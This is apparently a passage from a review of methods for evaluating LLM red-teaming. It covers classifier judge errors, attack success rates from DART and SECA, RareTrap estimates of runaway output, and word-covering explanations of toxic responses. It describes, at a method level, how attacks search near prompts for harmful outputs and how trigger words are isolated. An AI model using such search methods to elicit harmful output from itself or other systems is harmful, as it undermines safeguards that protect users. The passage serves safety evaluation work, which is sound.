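Llama 2 and Llama 3 were about equally safe according to one person's labels. OpenAI's classifier made Llama 3 look worse, and the HarmBench classifier made Llama 2 look worse. OpenAI's classifier flagged 58 responses, but the person had labelled only 13 of them as harmful. Most of its false positives on Llama 3 were refusals, typically of requests to make bombs or other weapons. One person's labels are a weak standard, but these refusals were clearly not successful attacks. The HarmBench classifier missed more than half of Llama 3's harmful responses, nearly all of them fake news, fake reviews or other misinformation.

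False alarms matter most when real failures are rare, as they are at DART's smaller budgets. Suppose 1% of a model's responses are harmful, and a classifier catches 80% of these but also flags 2% of the harmless ones. The measured success rate is then 0.8% + 1.98%, or about 2.8%, and about 70% of the apparent successes are false alarms.

### Other explanations for a failure

Nöther and colleagues point out that some reference prompts probably have no harmful prompt nearby, so nobody knows the highest success rate an attack could reach. If an attack succeeds on 4 of 100 reference prompts, those 4 may be the only ones with a harmful prompt within the budget, or there may be 40 and the attack missed 36 of them. The success rate is 4% in both cases, but the model is far less safe in the second.

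Searches for perturbations can be very weak. In the DART study, the token-by-token attacker did worse than the unmodified red-teaming prompts, so a tester who ran only that attacker would have missed failures that occur without any attack.

A prompt that survives several different attacks is more likely to be safe than one that survives a single attack. A tester could also check how well the search works by training a model to fail on certain prompts close to the reference prompts. If the search misses most of these planted failures, then finding no failures in other models is only weak evidence that they are safe.

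A lower success rate doesn't always mean a safer model, either. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for comparing success rates: they must estimate comparable quantities and measure them accurately. DART's rate counts one fixed response per prompt, whereas SECA, the attack that rewords multiple-choice questions, counted a success if the model erred in any of 30 tries. Comparing the two rates would be like the paper's example of comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one. A tester comparing two models should therefore use the same reference prompts, budget, number of tries and judge for both. Even then, a judge that makes more mistakes on one model than on the other can reverse the ranking.

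### Estimating how common a failure is

An ordinary attack finds failures but doesn't show how common they are. RareTrap, a method from Eshra and colleagues, estimates how often randomly generated prompts cause runaway output, meaning a response that reaches a set length, usually 20,000 tokens. Counting tokens also avoids the errors a classifier could make in judging the response.

Plain random sampling is wasteful when failures are rare. If one prompt in 1,000 causes runaway output, a sample of 1,000 will contain about one such prompt. RareTrap uses subset simulation, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones:

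1. The program draws 1,000 random vectors, turns each one into a prompt and records the length of the target's response.
2. It keeps the 100 vectors with the longest responses. Suppose these responses all have at least 900 tokens. About 10% of random prompts then draw a response that long.
3. It makes small random changes to the 100 vectors until it has 1,000 again, all with responses of at least 900 tokens. If a changed vector's response is too short, the program counts the old vector again instead.
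4. It keeps the top 100 once more. Suppose these responses have at least 3,000 tokens. Then 10% of 10%, or 1% of random prompts, draw a response that long.
5. It builds another set of 1,000, now with a minimum of 3,000 tokens. Suppose 100 of these reach 20,000 tokens. The estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001.

In general, if the program passes k thresholds before the last set, the estimate is:

probability = 0.1^k × (share of the last set that reaches the limit)

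For Claude Sonnet 4.6, a commercial model from early 2026, the program passed three thresholds, at 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens. It estimated the probability of a runaway response at 0.0335%, so about a third of the last set must have reached 20,000 tokens. The program used 3,700 prompts. The same number of purely random prompts would have produced about one runaway response.

Without a rule for accepting small changes, the search could drift towards vectors that random sampling would almost never draw, and the shares wouldn't describe random prompts. Each number in a vector comes from a normal distribution centred on 0, so values near 0 are common and large ones are rare. The program therefore always accepts a change towards 0, but accepts a change away from 0 only some of the time. For example, it accepts a move from 1.0 to 1.5 with a probability of e^(−(1.5² − 1²)/2), or about 0.54. It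 then checks the length of the response as before.

Eshra and colleagues compared RareTrap with plain random sampling in four cases. In each, the average of five RareTrap runs fell within the 95% confidence interval from random sampling. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities these tests covered. Results for the commercial models are also uncertain because the models' responses vary from run to run, so a prompt can pass a threshold by chance.

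The runaway responses can be more useful to a developer than the estimated probability. Several models generated text saying that the prompt was unreadable and that they should ask for clarification, then kept going. Qwen3.5-9B produced a sensible reply, labelled it final, then kept revising it until it hit the limit. This points to a problem with stopping, which the developer can work on directly. Eshra and colleagues suggest using such prompts as test cases or training data, then estimating the probability again to see whether it has fallen.

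### The estimate depends on how the prompts are made

RareTrap's estimates depend on both the model and how the prompts are generated. For Nemotron-Nano-9B, the estimate was 54.5% when the program built prompts from the model's own token embeddings, but 0.93% when it used those of a small Qwen model. Prompt length can also affect the estimate. For Qwen3-14B, it fell from 1.0% to 0.09% when prompts built from the small Qwen model's embeddings were lengthened from 20 to 80 tokens.

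*Diffusion Language Models for Perplexity-Aware Black-Box Attacks* compares the random mapping, which produces gibberish in rare scripts, with a diffusion model that writes rough English. The table shows the estimated share of prompts that cause runaway output in six of the ten models tested:

| Target model | Random mapping | Diffusion mapping |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.034% | 0.37% |
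| GPT-5.4 | 1.3% | 0.46% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.8% | 11.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 9.0% | 0.21% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16% | 1.2% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 100% | 100% |

With the random mapping, Claude Sonnet 4.6 looks about 40 times less prone to runaway output than GPT-5.4. With the diffusion mapping, the two are within a factor of 1.6 and their 95% intervals overlap, so it isn't clear that they differ. The order of some other models reverses. Mistral-7B looks five times more prone than GPT-OSS-20B on gibberish, but GPT-OSS-20B looks about 54 times more prone on rough English.

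The random-mapping figures come from one run per model, so the factor of 40 is rough, but chance is unlikely to explain differences as large as Mistral's. The researchers repeated the diffusion runs three times, and on seven of the ten models the estimates agreed within a factor of 1.5.

Claude's low rate on gibberish was partly due to the provider's safety filter, which blocked 73% of the random prompts. Counting only the 27% that got through raises the estimate from 0.034% to about 0.12%, still roughly a tenth of GPT-5.4's. Assuming the blocked prompts would have behaved like the others, the filter explains some of the gap between the two models. A tester who saw only the overall rate would have attributed the filter's effect to the model.

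Neither column predicts how often runaway output happens in real use. Eshra and colleagues state that their figures are "not estimates of deployment prevalence", and the diffusion model's web page fragments aren't typical requests either. A developer who wants to predict that frequency needs prompts like those of actual users. Even the ranking of models holds only for the kind of prompt that produced the estimates.

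### Finding the words responsible

Once a tester has a prompt that causes a bad response, they can look for the part responsible. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (Goethals, Provost and Sedoc, 2026) describes a program that does this. The program runs the prompt many times, because responses vary, and uses a classifier to score each response. It then replaces one word with underscores, runs the prompt again, and repeats this for every word. If replacing a word brings the combined score below a chosen threshold, that word is an explanation. The program also tries combinations of words, and accepts one only if no smaller part of it would be enough.

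In a simple example, GPT-2, a small early model, was given the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog" 100 times. The stories were negative on average. Without the word "horrible", the average became positive, but GPT-2 still wrote a good number of negative stories. Whether "horrible" explains the negative stories therefore depends on the threshold the tester sets. If the tester had wanted almost no negative stories, removing the word wouldn't have been enough.

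Real cases are harder to interpret. One prompt was an unfinished sentence about the news site Breitbart publishing a call to fly the Confederate flag. Llama 3.1 8B continued it with toxic text in 9 of 100 runs. Covering either the name "Bannon" or the word "Under" reduced this to 0, and covering "published" reduced it to 2. "Under" isn't an offensive word, so covering it may have changed how the model continued the whole sentence, for instance by making the prompt look less like a news report.

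Some of these explanations may also be due to chance. Goethals and colleagues chose the prompts that had produced the most toxic responses, so the true rates are probably lower than the measured ones. On the same prompt, a smaller model, OLMo, gave 6 toxic responses in 100. If its true rate was 3%, covering a word that has no effect on toxicity would still produce no toxic responses in 100 about 5% of the time (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05). The prompt has 17 words, so we should expect about one to look like a perfect explanation by chance.

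Testing the words in new prompts is more convincing. In an experiment on political leaning, OLMo wrote news stories from headlines, and the program identified the words that most often led to right-leaning stories. The researchers then picked 100 new headlines that contained many of the top 20 words. Replacing those words with synonyms cut the share of right-leaning stories from 49.8% to 31.4%.

The evidence that explanations help red-teamers is weaker. New prompts built around five words from the explanations led to toxic responses 3.0% of the time, compared with 2.3% for words drawn at random from the most toxic prompts and 0.6% for the original dataset. With 100 new prompts of each kind, and counting each prompt as one observation, the difference between 3.0% and 2.3% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so it could easily be due to chance.

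Covering words could still help interpret DART's successes. DART looks for a failure near a given prompt, while Goethals and colleagues start from a failure and look for its cause. A tester could cover the unfinished ending of a DART rewrite and see whether the toxic response disappears. If it does, the broken sentence probably matters more than the topic. The tester could do the same with any insult DART added. This would take many more queries than DART itself, since covering each of 20 words and collecting 100 responses each time requires 2,000 responses per prompt.

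The method can't explain a failure that doesn't depend on the prompt's wording. If a model leans to one side politically whatever the prompt, covering words won't change that, and the method finds no explanation. Goethals and colleagues consider the lack of an explanation informative too, because it suggests that the cause lies in the model rather than the prompt.
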